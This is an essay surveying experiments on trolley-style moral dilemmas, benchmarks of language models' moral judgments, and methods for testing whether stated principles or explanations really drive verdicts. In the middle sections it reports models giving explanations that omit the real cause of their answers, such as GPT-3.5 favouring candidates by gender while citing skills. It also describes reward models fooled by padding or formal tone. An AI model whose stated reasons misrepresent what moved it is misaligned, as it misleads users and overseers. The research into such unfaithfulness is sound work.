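In one set of four scenarios, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body slows a boxcar heading for five people. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would prevent the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Frank pushes the man off the footbridge with his hands. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests action against omission, comparing Evan with Dennis tests means against side effect, and comparing Evan with Frank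 tests physical contact.

| Principle | Average difference in rating | Smallest and largest difference | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 0.89 | 0.26 and 1.69 | 81% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 0.46 | 0.24 and 1.12 | 32% |
| Harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it | 0.47 | 0.10 and 1.07 | 60% |

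All 18 differences were in the predicted direction, and 17 were statistically significant. But each effect varied a lot in size from story to story, so its average is uncertain with only six stories per principle. If we treat the six contact pairs as a sample of the stories the researchers could have written, the 95% interval for the contact effect runs from about 0.05 to 0.90 points.

Cushman and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings on pairs where those ratings had followed the principle. They showed each person both scenarios side by side, with a reminder of which one that person had found more permissible. People could usually explain their ratings when the difference was between acting and not acting. When it was between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, people expressed uncertainty about how to justify their ratings in 22% of explanations and denied that the two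 cases differed morally in 17%.

Most people could identify contact as a factor, but 13% of explanations denied that it mattered. One participant admitted having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

A method that induces principles from people's written reasons as well as their verdicts, as Bell and colleagues' does, would therefore probably find the principle about omissions. It could easily miss the one about means and side effects, which moved ratings about as much as contact did. These ratings do not show whether a principle that people cannot state can still be their reason.

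The three labels may also stand in for something simpler. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also change nonmoral judgments. They argue that the distinctions affect moral verdicts through these nonmoral judgments. For example, a reader might see Jeff as less of a cause of the man's death than Evan. A principle about omissions would then fit the verdicts only because omissions usually seem to cause less.

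### Was it the touch or the push?

Frank differs from Evan in making physical contact with the victim and in using the strength of his own muscles. *Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) calls this second difference personal force, which is present when the force that directly hits the victim comes from the agent's muscles. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without contact. Shooting someone, or dropping them through a trap door, involves neither.

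The researchers wrote four versions of the footbridge story, in which a man called Joe can stop a trolley by making a workman fall onto the track. Each row of the table differs from the next in one feature.

| How Joe makes the workman fall | Joe is nearby | Joe touches him | Joe uses personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
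| Opens a trap door with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trap door with a remote switch | No | No | No |

Each of 468 people read one version and rated the act on a nine-point scale. Replacing the pole with a nearby switch, which removed personal force, made the act more acceptable by 0.40 standard deviations (*p* = 0.006). Removing contact (*p* = 0.23) and moving Joe away (*p* = 0.74) made no significant difference.

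They then returned to one of the 2006 stories, in which a speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers in time only by losing a passenger. In the original experiment, contact had lowered the rating by 0.89 points. They added a version in which the agent pushes the passenger out with an oar. The average ratings were 2.28 for pushing by hand, 2.33 for pushing with the oar, and 3.30 for accelerating so that the passenger tumbles off the back.

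Greene and colleagues conclude that the earlier effect of contact was an effect of personal force. The 2006 pairs were carefully constructed, and everyone who judged them saw the same numbers of deaths, but contact and force still varied together in the crucial pairs. If a language model had induced "harm is worse when the agent touches the victim" from those ratings, the principle would have passed the 2006 test.

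However, the evidence against contact is weaker than the evidence for force. About 30 people read each version of the speedboat story, so the difference between hand and oar is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. That range includes the average contact effect of 0.47 from 2006.

The researchers also checked whether readers doubted the stories. After giving a verdict, each person estimated how likely it was that the result would be as described, worse or better. People who expected a worse result found the act less acceptable, but the effect of force remained after the researchers controlled for these estimates. This check addresses one failure of information equivalence but not others. For example, readers may assume that a man willing to shove someone to his death must be unusually callous.

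### Force matters when the harm is deliberate

In all four footbridge versions, Joe uses the workman's body as a means. A second experiment crossed personal force with the distinction between means and side effect, and gave each of 366 people one of four stories. Two were close to Ned's and Oscar's loops, which involve no personal force. In the other two, a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and a switch that would save five people. In one, Joe runs for the switch and collides with the man, knocking him off as a side effect. In the other, Joe has to push the man out of his way to reach the switch.

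The deliberate push got significantly lower ratings than the other three stories, which did not differ significantly from one another. The interaction was significant (*p* = 0.006). Greene and colleagues also report no overall effect of force, but their printed *F* statistic of 4.85 would give a *p* of about 0.03, not the printed 0.29. One of the two must be a misprint, but this doesn't affect the interaction.

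They then reanalysed the 2006 ratings of the 19 dilemmas in which somebody acts, recording whether each dilemma involved personal force. The table gives the average ratings on the seven-point scale, where lower means less permissible.

| | No personal force | Personal force | Effect of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 | −0.66 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 | +0.28 |
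| Effect of harm being a means | −0.67 | −1.61 | |

Force again lowered ratings only when the harm was a means. The small increase for side effects was not significant. However, the stories in the four cells are not matched, so they may differ in other ways.

The two analyses disagree about whether the distinction between means and side effect matters when the agent uses no force. The reanalysis shows a gap of 0.67 points, and Hauser and colleagues found 16 percentage points for Ned and Oscar. The 2009 experiment found no significant difference between two very similar stories. But with groups of 152 and 74 people, an effect as large as the one for Ned and Oscar would reach significance only about two times in three. The distinction most likely has a modest effect by itself and a larger one when the agent uses force.

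In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated these experiments in Eastern, Southern and Western clusters of countries. Personal force made the act less acceptable in all three. The evidence for an interaction between personal force and intention was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where the result depended on which participants the analysis excluded. The study found no strong link between a culture's individualism or collectivism and its verdicts.

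The effect of force is therefore the better established of the two. The principle that pushing is worse if it is deliberate still needs testing outside the West, and outside stories about killing one person to save five.

### Reusing published vignettes to test models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, turned experiments like these into tests of language models. They transcribed 62 moral stories from four papers, along with 144 stories about causation from 20 others, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people. Two experts labelled the moral stories on five factors:

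- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether the agent uses personal force
- whether the victim would have died anyway
- whether the agent also benefits
- whether the agent intervenes on the source of the threat or on its potential victims

The researchers measured each factor's effect, for people and for each model, as the average answer to stories with the factor minus the average answer to stories without it. People found harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 reacted to personal force similarly to people. Those models are now several generations old, so the findings are weak evidence about current ones.

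Nie and colleagues call their subtraction an AMCE, but they collected existing stories instead of assigning factors at random. If personal force appeared mostly in stories where the victim is used as a means, the estimated effect of force would include some of the effect of being used as a means. The models' training data may also have included well-known dilemmas.

### Consequences, suffering and family

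Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used less familiar dilemmas, taken from MoralChoice, an existing collection of short dilemmas in which one option breaks a rule such as "Do not kill" and the other keeps it. They selected 302 of them, had GPT-4o write up to three edited versions of each, and reviewed the edited versions by hand. They call the result Contextual MoralChoice.

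In one base case, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist edit adds that killing him "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The emotional edit adds the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording". The relational edit replaces the hostages with "your family". All the edits are meant to make breaking the rule more attractive.

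The researchers asked 22 models about each version of the cases 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the answers. Nearly every model moved towards breaking the rule, and most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. The size of the shift hardly depended on how often a model broke the rule in the base cases, so a model that looks strict on unedited dilemmas may be no harder to move. The rule at stake mattered more, with average shifts ranging from 0.4 points for consequentialist edits to dilemmas about cheating to 15.7 points for relational edits to dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure.

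The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. I calculated the model figures in the table as weighted averages of the published group results, using the 108 dilemmas that have all three edits.

| Edit | People, 20 dilemmas (95% interval) | Average of 22 models, 108 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points (4 to 13) | 10 points |
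| Emotional | 10.5 points (4 to 18) | 6 points |
| Relational | 12.2 points (5 to 19) | 5 points |

People's verdicts shifted most when the victims were family or friends, and models' verdicts shifted most when the benefits of breaking the rule were stated explicitly. The ranking for people is uncertain because the three intervals overlap heavily. The participants were mostly young Europeans whom the researchers told to answer by gut feeling, which may have favoured family ties over calculation.

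Sauter and Schirmer then measured how often a model agreed with the human majority on a base case, counting shared indecision as agreement, and whether the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the model most. They conclude that these two kinds of similarity are largely separate. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of base cases, but its shifts under emotional edits had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs. GPT-5.1 agreed on 45% of base cases, but none of its three correlations with human shifts was above 0.11.

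Base agreement therefore doesn't guarantee similar shifts, but it is still some guide to them. Across all 22 models, it correlates at about 0.6 with the average of the three shift correlations. The human figures are also noisy. If the 132 people were evenly spread, about 33 read each version of a dilemma, and the measured shift for one dilemma would typically be off by about 11 or 12 points. The standard deviation of the shifts across dilemmas was only 11 to 16 points, so much of that variation could be chance. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would show a modest correlation.

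### What the three edits bundle together

Each edit in the hostage case changes more than its label indicates. The base case does not mention further crimes, so the consequentialist edit adds a new benefit as well as drawing attention to an existing one. The emotional edit adds a recording of screams, from which readers may infer that the gang is hurting the hostages, that time is short, and that the hostages can still be saved. Each inference gives a reason to kill the leader, even to someone who cares only about the amount of harm. The 10.5-point shift therefore does not show that vivid suffering affects verdicts independently of these inferences.

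The relational edit is meant to introduce a duty to protect one's family, but it may also change how many people the reader imagines. "A group of hostages" could be twenty strangers, while "your family" probably means about four people. If so, the edit lowers the number of lives at stake, and the measured effect of family ties would be too small. Writing "five hostages" and "five members of your family" would fix this. For the emotional edit, both versions could state that the gang has not injured anyone, and the experimenter could ask readers how much danger they thought the hostages were in.

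The edits also lengthen the descriptions, from an average of 36 words in the base cases to 46 after a consequentialist edit and 49 after an emotional one, and the extra words always support breaking the rule. A judge that favoured whichever option had more text supporting it would produce the same shifts. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant edits as a control.

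Morally irrelevant changes can have large effects on models' verdicts. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and rewrote each in 26 other ways, changing only the pronoun, name or stated gender of the subject. They asked nine models whether each sentence was fair. Grok 4, the most accurate, was 19.6% more likely to answer "fair" when the subject was a non-binary person in the third person singular, and 22.9% more likely to answer "unfair" when the sentence addressed a group of men. These are the extremes among 27 versions, so they overstate the effect of a typical placebo edit, but they are larger than most of the shifts in Contextual MoralChoice.

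Two more edits would show how much of those shifts comes from the considerations themselves. A neutral edit could add that the recording picks up the sound of traffic. The other could add an equally long and vivid sentence that favours the rule, such as a description of the gang leader's daughter waiting for him at home. If the judge is weighing suffering, the sentence about the daughter should move verdicts back towards sparing him, and the neutral edit should not change them.

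## How do principles extracted by language models fare when they are tested?

People chose the considerations tested in those experiments, many of them from philosophy. A language model can write dozens of principles from one set of verdicts, so a researcher needs to know how many of those principles name something that affects the verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from tests on AI systems, because researchers can cheaply question them many times without earlier answers affecting later ones.

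### Adding and removing the named behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested explanations of the scores that reward models give to chatbots' answers. They took pairs of answers to the same question and had a language model write three explanations of why one scored higher. Each explanation names a single behaviour that is more evident in the higher-scoring answer, such as answering the question before giving context.

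Another language model then edited both answers. It added or strengthened the behaviour in the lower-scoring answer and removed or weakened it in the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed the adding test if the lower-scoring answer's score rose, and the removing test if the higher-scoring answer's score fell.

He and colleagues also measured how well each explanation fitted its pair. A language model was given the explanation without the scores and picked the answer that should win if only that explanation counted. The table gives the results for one of three reward models.

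| Source of the explanations | Fits the pair | Passes adding | Passes removing | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list of attributes | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, then trained on test results | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

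The attributes from the fixed list fitted as well as GPT-4o's own explanations but passed both tests far less often. Accuracy as Clifford and colleagues define it would not have shown this difference. On the other two reward models, GPT-4o's own explanations fitted 79.2% and 76.9% of the time and passed both tests 35.0% and 38.1% of the time.

Fit is an easy standard to meet here because GPT-4o had been shown which answer scored higher, and He and colleagues measured fit on the same pair it had just read. Two answers usually differ in many ways, so an explanation can name a real difference that had no effect on the score.

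To improve the explanations, the researchers had a small model write several for each of 4,000 pairs and ran both tests on each one. They then trained the model to favour explanations that passed both tests over those that did not. Across three reward models and three small models, 38.0% to 48.4% of explanations for new pairs passed both tests, and 82.2% to 91.6% fitted.

### Failed explanations and failed edits

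An explanation can fail because the behaviour doesn't affect the reward model's score, or because the edit went wrong. It can also pass by luck, since any change of score in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, explanations would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's explanations passed the single tests 44% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

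The passes were not random, however. The published rates for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 imply these counts:

| | Passed both tests | Passed exactly one | Passed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's 900 explanations | 315 | 217 | 368 |
| Expected if edits moved scores at random | 225 | 450 | 225 |

Many of the 368 double failures are probably explanations that could not be tested. The editing procedure skips an explanation if the behaviour it names does not clearly separate the two answers, or if no small edit can change that behaviour. The pass rates are exact fractions of 900 (three explanations for each of 300 pairs), so He and colleagues apparently counted skipped explanations as failures. Others among the 368 may name a behaviour that lowers the score.

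A rough estimate is possible if we assume that explanations naming a real cause always pass both tests, that those naming an ignored behaviour have an independent 50% chance of passing each test, and that the rest fail both. The 217 explanations that passed only one test would then be half of those naming an ignored behaviour. That group would total 434, and about 108 of them would pass both tests by luck. This leaves about 206 explanations (23%) that name a real cause and 260 (29%) that nobody could edit or that point the wrong way.

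On these assumptions, skipped edits explain at most 29 points of the 44-point gap between fitting (79%) and passing both tests (35%). They probably explain less, because a behaviour that does not separate the two answers will rarely fit the pair either. The 23% may be too low, since a weak edit or one with side effects can make a real cause fail.

It is also hard to tell how clean the completed edits were. Two language models gave the edits to 50 pairs average ratings between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits. In one published example, the behaviour being tested was inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. The lower-scoring answer ended with an irrelevant question about whether there are water waves on the moon. The edit replaced it with a question about the type of wave, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Some of the rise may come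 from losing the irrelevant question, because removing the invitation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by only 0.3.

Comparing an edited answer with its original measures the effects of the intended edit together with any other changes the rewriting made. The second rewrite in RATE is designed to cancel the effects of those other changes. Training the explainer on the test results could make this problem worse, because it would learn to name behaviours whose edits raise the score, even if the unintended changes cause the rise.

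The researchers also ran an experiment that does not depend on the explanations passing the same tests again. Explanations that had passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people pointed to six suspicious behaviours, such as padding an answer, making it sound more formal, or adding a confidence range. The researchers added these behaviours to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward models on the resulting pairs. On a benchmark of superficial tricks that fool reward models, this raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 points more than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The advantage is small, but it suggests that at least some of the explanations identified real causes.

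### Concepts that a model cites and concepts that move it

Language models also explain their own answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, checked whether the concepts in such explanations were the ones that influenced the answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, preferring a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, yet none of its explanations mentioned gender.

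The full method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, skills and genders.
2. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrites the question with that concept removed. In questions that compare two people, it also writes versions that change the concept's value, usually by swapping it between them.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
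4. The researchers calculate how far each edit moved the answers, and how often the explanations cited the concept.
5. They correlate these two quantities across the concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in line with their influence, and a negative score means that they tend to cite the less influential ones.

The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

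effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) ln [ *P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*) ]

where *P*(*y*) is the share of answers *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) is the share after the edit. If a concept has several edits, the effects are averaged. For the nursing question, the effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42, while the citation rate is zero.

Two samples of 50 answers will differ somewhat by chance, and because the divergence cannot be negative, this noise always looks like a small effect. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting one statistical model to the whole data set. The model assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender strongly affects the answers to several questions about job applicants, the model treats a sizeable effect as more likely in the others too, so it can estimate the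 effect for each question from less data.

They applied the method to 30 ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The table gives the scores, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

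The intervals are too wide to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced them all, but the individual questions are informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model is asked who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made the model cautious, although it explained its caution by saying the question was ambiguous.

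Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern on a question about treating a 19-year-old patient who was refusing food. Its answers depended most on her mental state on arrival (an effect of 0.32), which it never cited. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Three problems limit the method's use for moral principles. The divergence has no sign, so it can show that a concept matters but not whether it counts for or against an act. GPT-4o's edits sometimes contained errors, and it rarely flagged incoherent edits when asked to. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. Matton and colleagues suggest editing several concepts at once, which is also the remedy for overdetermined verdicts.

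Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied moral justifications specifically but did not edit any cases. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. Language models sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, the highest of which appeal to abstract principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, and the average stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Most models' choices were consistent with their justifications, but several mid-sized models gave high-stage justifications for choices typical of lower stages. A justification that would suit any dilemma cannot explain why a model's verdicts differ between dilemmas, and finding the reason would require editing the dilemmas.

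### Predicting what an edit will change

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of odd model behaviour that arose in ordinary use. They sampled 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviours. Claude then investigated the causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and sampling 30 new responses after each one. Each investigation cost one to two dollars.

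In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, wrongly described a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When Claude renamed the parameters to a and b and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

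Karvonen and colleagues based their claims on the measured results of the edits, because many of Claude's written explanations were probably wrong in part. Each claim had the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. Most false claims are plausible, because Claude had thought the edit worth trying.

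The wide gap between 15 and 50 points allows for sampling noise. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of a change is up to about 13 points, so chance will rarely produce a 50-point change. The "false" labels are less reliable. An edit with a real effect of 20 points would measure 15 or less about a third of the time, so some edits with that label probably have a modest effect.

The researchers also removed claims whose edits changed more than one thing, and checked whether the rest would reproduce. An agent read the description of each edit, such as "rename the parameters," and made the edit again in its own way. About 90% of the claims reproduced. The same check would suit moral principles, because if reliance matters to judges, it should matter however an editor words it.

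Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools for reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, help to predict which claims are true. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
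- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes in words the activations at a chosen point in the text
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with short labels

None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the score was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them.

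The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only three. A test of a principle has to establish that link, and in this study doing so required an edit. Methods that intervene on a model's activations might do better, but the researchers excluded them because such methods come close to running the experiment.

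Proposing the right explanation seems to be easier than picking it out from other candidates. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours whose causes the developers of the natural-language autoencoder had found with it, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The models included the right cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour. If the same is true of moral verdicts, a list of induced principles will often include the real ones, and the difficulty will be picking them out.

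In one part of the study, on moral verdicts, the researchers trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then tested them on posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the user had added an opinion about who was in the wrong. The models had to predict whether they would have reached a different verdict without the opinion. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. Afterwards it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of the cases where it had not. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, raised no false alarms after training but recognised only 11% of the changed verdicts.

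### Tests on people

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had a language model extract principles from people's moral verdicts, edited cases to test each principle, and then asked people for new verdicts. The closest studies are about other kinds of behaviour.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) used one language model to propose hypotheses about a set of texts and another to test them statistically, controlling for possible confounders. Earlier methods had found, for example, that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speaker in the US Congress as a Republican. That pattern held overall only because Republicans had the majority in most of the sessions studied, and it reversed in other sessions. When data scientists reviewed the hypotheses by hand, fewer than 5% were false discoveries, compared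 with 20% to 25% for earlier methods.

The researchers also ran an experiment with a large consumer brand on what makes people sign up through a form. A version based on the model's hypotheses increased sign-ups by 344%. This shows that a language model's hypotheses can lead to changes that affect what people do, but it would support a particular hypothesis only if the two versions of the form differed only in the feature that hypothesis describes.

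Testing in a single domain can also mislead. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross generated hypotheses about which texts attract engagement. Mentioning multimedia such as videos increased engagement in one domain but decreased it in another.

Language models cannot replace the people in such a study, because an edit that greatly changes people's ratings may barely change a model's, as happened in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Models could still help write and check the edits.

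### A design for principles from people's verdicts

A study of people's verdicts would need to guard against principles that fit only the original judges or cases, and against a test so easy that any moral-sounding principle would pass. The following design does both:

1. Divide the people and the cases into a discovery half and a test half. Collect verdicts from the discovery people on the discovery cases.
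2. Have a language model extract ten principles from these verdicts, for example by Inverse Constitutional AI. One verdict can rest on several unrelated reasons, as Bell and colleagues point out, so the list should include rival principles.
3. Shuffle the verdicts among the cases and have the same model extract ten control principles from the result.
4. Give all 20 principles to someone who does not know which are controls. For each, that person registers the feature to edit, the predicted direction and the smallest effect that would matter.
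5. Make two versions of each test case to which a principle applies. One changes the named feature, and the other is a placebo edit of the same kind. Blind raters check both.
6. Collect verdicts from the test people, showing each person only one version of any case.

Comparing the two edited versions with each other avoids the need to judge the original and cancels any effect of rewriting that both versions share. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper, describes a useful first step for studies of free-text answers, in which researchers check on held-out texts that there is a difference to explain before a language model proposes themes. For moral verdicts, they would check that a model trained on the discovery verdicts can predict verdicts on other cases. If it cannot, there is little for any principle to explain.

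A language model can produce plausible moral principles without seeing any verdicts, so the test needs control principles, which the model writes after being given shuffled verdicts. "Lying is worse when it hurts someone" would probably pass even as a control. Its success would show that people care about harm, but not that the model had learned this from the data. If the controls passed as often as the principles extracted from the real verdicts, the extraction would have added nothing to what the model could produce without the data.

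Such a study would be expensive. Suppose each principle's effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the smallest effect that matters is 10 points. With 80 cases for each principle and 20 people judging each version, the standard error is at most about 2.9 points. That gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect in the registered direction, after a correction for testing ten principles. Each principle needs 3,200 verdicts, so all 20 principles need 64,000, which would take 3,200 people judging 20 cases each. A principle that applies to only one case in ten would also need a pool of 800 test cases to yield 80 it applies to.

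Ten principles of each kind would still be too few to compare pass rates with confidence. Even if both kinds were equally likely to pass, a split at least as uneven as seven extracted principles passing and three controls passing would occur about 18% of the time. Researchers would do better to compare average effect sizes, or to extract more principles and test each one less precisely. Either way, they should draw test cases from more than one source, so that they don't mistake an effect that reverses between domains for a general principle.

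## Does a principle that passes the test state the reason behind the verdict?

If verdicts move in the predicted direction when an experimenter edits the feature a principle names, and placebo edits have no such effect, then the feature matters to the judges. But they may not be following the principle, because a different one could predict the same changes.

Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley uses him as a means and harms him by personal force. Diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it kills someone else, does neither. People condemn the push far more often, which supports "do not use a person as a means" just as well as "do not harm anyone by personal force". More pairs that differ in both respects would support both principles equally.

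### Finding cases on which rivals disagree

An experimenter can separate two principles by treating each as a rule about one feature and writing a story for each combination of the features.

| What the agent does to save five people | "Do not use a person as a means" | "Do not harm anyone by personal force" |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the trolley towards one person | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pushes a man in front of it | Wrong | Wrong |
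| Drops a man in front of it through a trap door | Wrong | Allowed |
| Knocks a man off a bridge by accident while running to the switch | Allowed | Wrong |

Only the trap door and the collision can separate the principles. Greene and colleagues tested both kinds of story, and people judged the trap door more leniently than the first principle implies and the collision more leniently than the second implies. "Do not deliberately harm anyone by personal force" fits these verdicts better than either original principle, and it would have been hard to find from footbridge and switch cases alone.

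### Thomson's loop

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who asks in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) why a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, although a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to save five patients who need organs. One answer is that only the surgeon uses the person he kills. Thomson suggests testing this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. The bystander could, but the surgeon could not.

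She then imagines that the side track, with the man on it, loops back towards the five, so that a trolley sent along it would reach them from the other direction if the man's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs this man as much as the surgeon needs the man whose organs he would take. Thomson still thinks the bystander may turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. She concludes that a ban on using people cannot explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. Her own explanation is that the bystander redirects an existing threat from five people to one, without using means that themselves infringe the man's rights.

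Frances Kamm explains the loop differently, using what she calls the doctrine of triple effect, which Liao (2008) sets out in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. Kamm distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. In her example, you throw a party to have fun. You wouldn't throw it if you had to clean up alone, but you expect your friends to feel indebted and help. You throw the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

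Kamm thinks the same is true of the loop. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. The trolley will then come round towards them from behind, and the bystander goes ahead because the man's body will stop it. He would not have turned the trolley if the man had not been there, but Kamm denies that this shows an intention to hit him. Likewise, you would not have held the party if the guests had not felt indebted, but making them feel indebted was not your aim.

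The three principles agree about the ordinary cases:

| Principle | Side track | Loop | Footbridge push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect: do not harm someone as a means | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Triple effect: do not act in order to harm someone | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong |
| Redirecting an existing threat is allowed, but creating a new one is not | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong |

The loop separates double effect from the other two principles but can't separate those two from each other. Another of Kamm's cases might, in which the trolley would jump over the man on the loop unless the bystander gave it an extra push. Kamm thinks that anyone who gave this push would clearly intend to hit the man, so the push would be wrong under triple effect, but it might still count as redirecting an existing threat. An experimenter could compare verdicts with and without the push, although the push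 adds a second action, which would need its own control.

Liao doubts that triple effect explains the loop. The bystander has as much reason to protect the five from behind as from the front, so it is implausible that his aim was only to prevent a collision from the front. Kamm also argues that the bystander did not look for ways to hit the man and would not try another way if this one failed, so he does not intend to hit him. Liao replies with a case in which a guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The guest notices that the nuts would kill his enemy, and passes them. He did not look for a way to kill his enemy and will not try again if his enemy does not eat them, but he plainly intends the death.

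Liao also questions whether the distinction matters morally. Suppose you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but only because you know he will insist on paying. You seem to be taking advantage of him, even though getting him to pay is not your aim.

### What verdicts on the loop can settle

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, showed visitors to the Moral Machine website three trolley cases (the side track, the loop and the footbridge) in random order. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person on the side track, 72% on the loop and 51% at the footbridge. This ranking was the same in all 42 countries. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

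The loop would have had the same figure as the footbridge if everyone followed only double effect, and the same figure as the side track if everyone followed only triple effect. The actual figure is in between and closer to the side track. Awad and colleagues point out that many people find it hard to decide whether the man's death on the loop is intended, so a person who allows the loop may reject the principle about means, or may accept it and think that this death is not a means. An experimenter can ask people whether the bystander acted in order to hit the man, but their verdicts could influence their answers, so the question should go to a separate group that has not judged the act.

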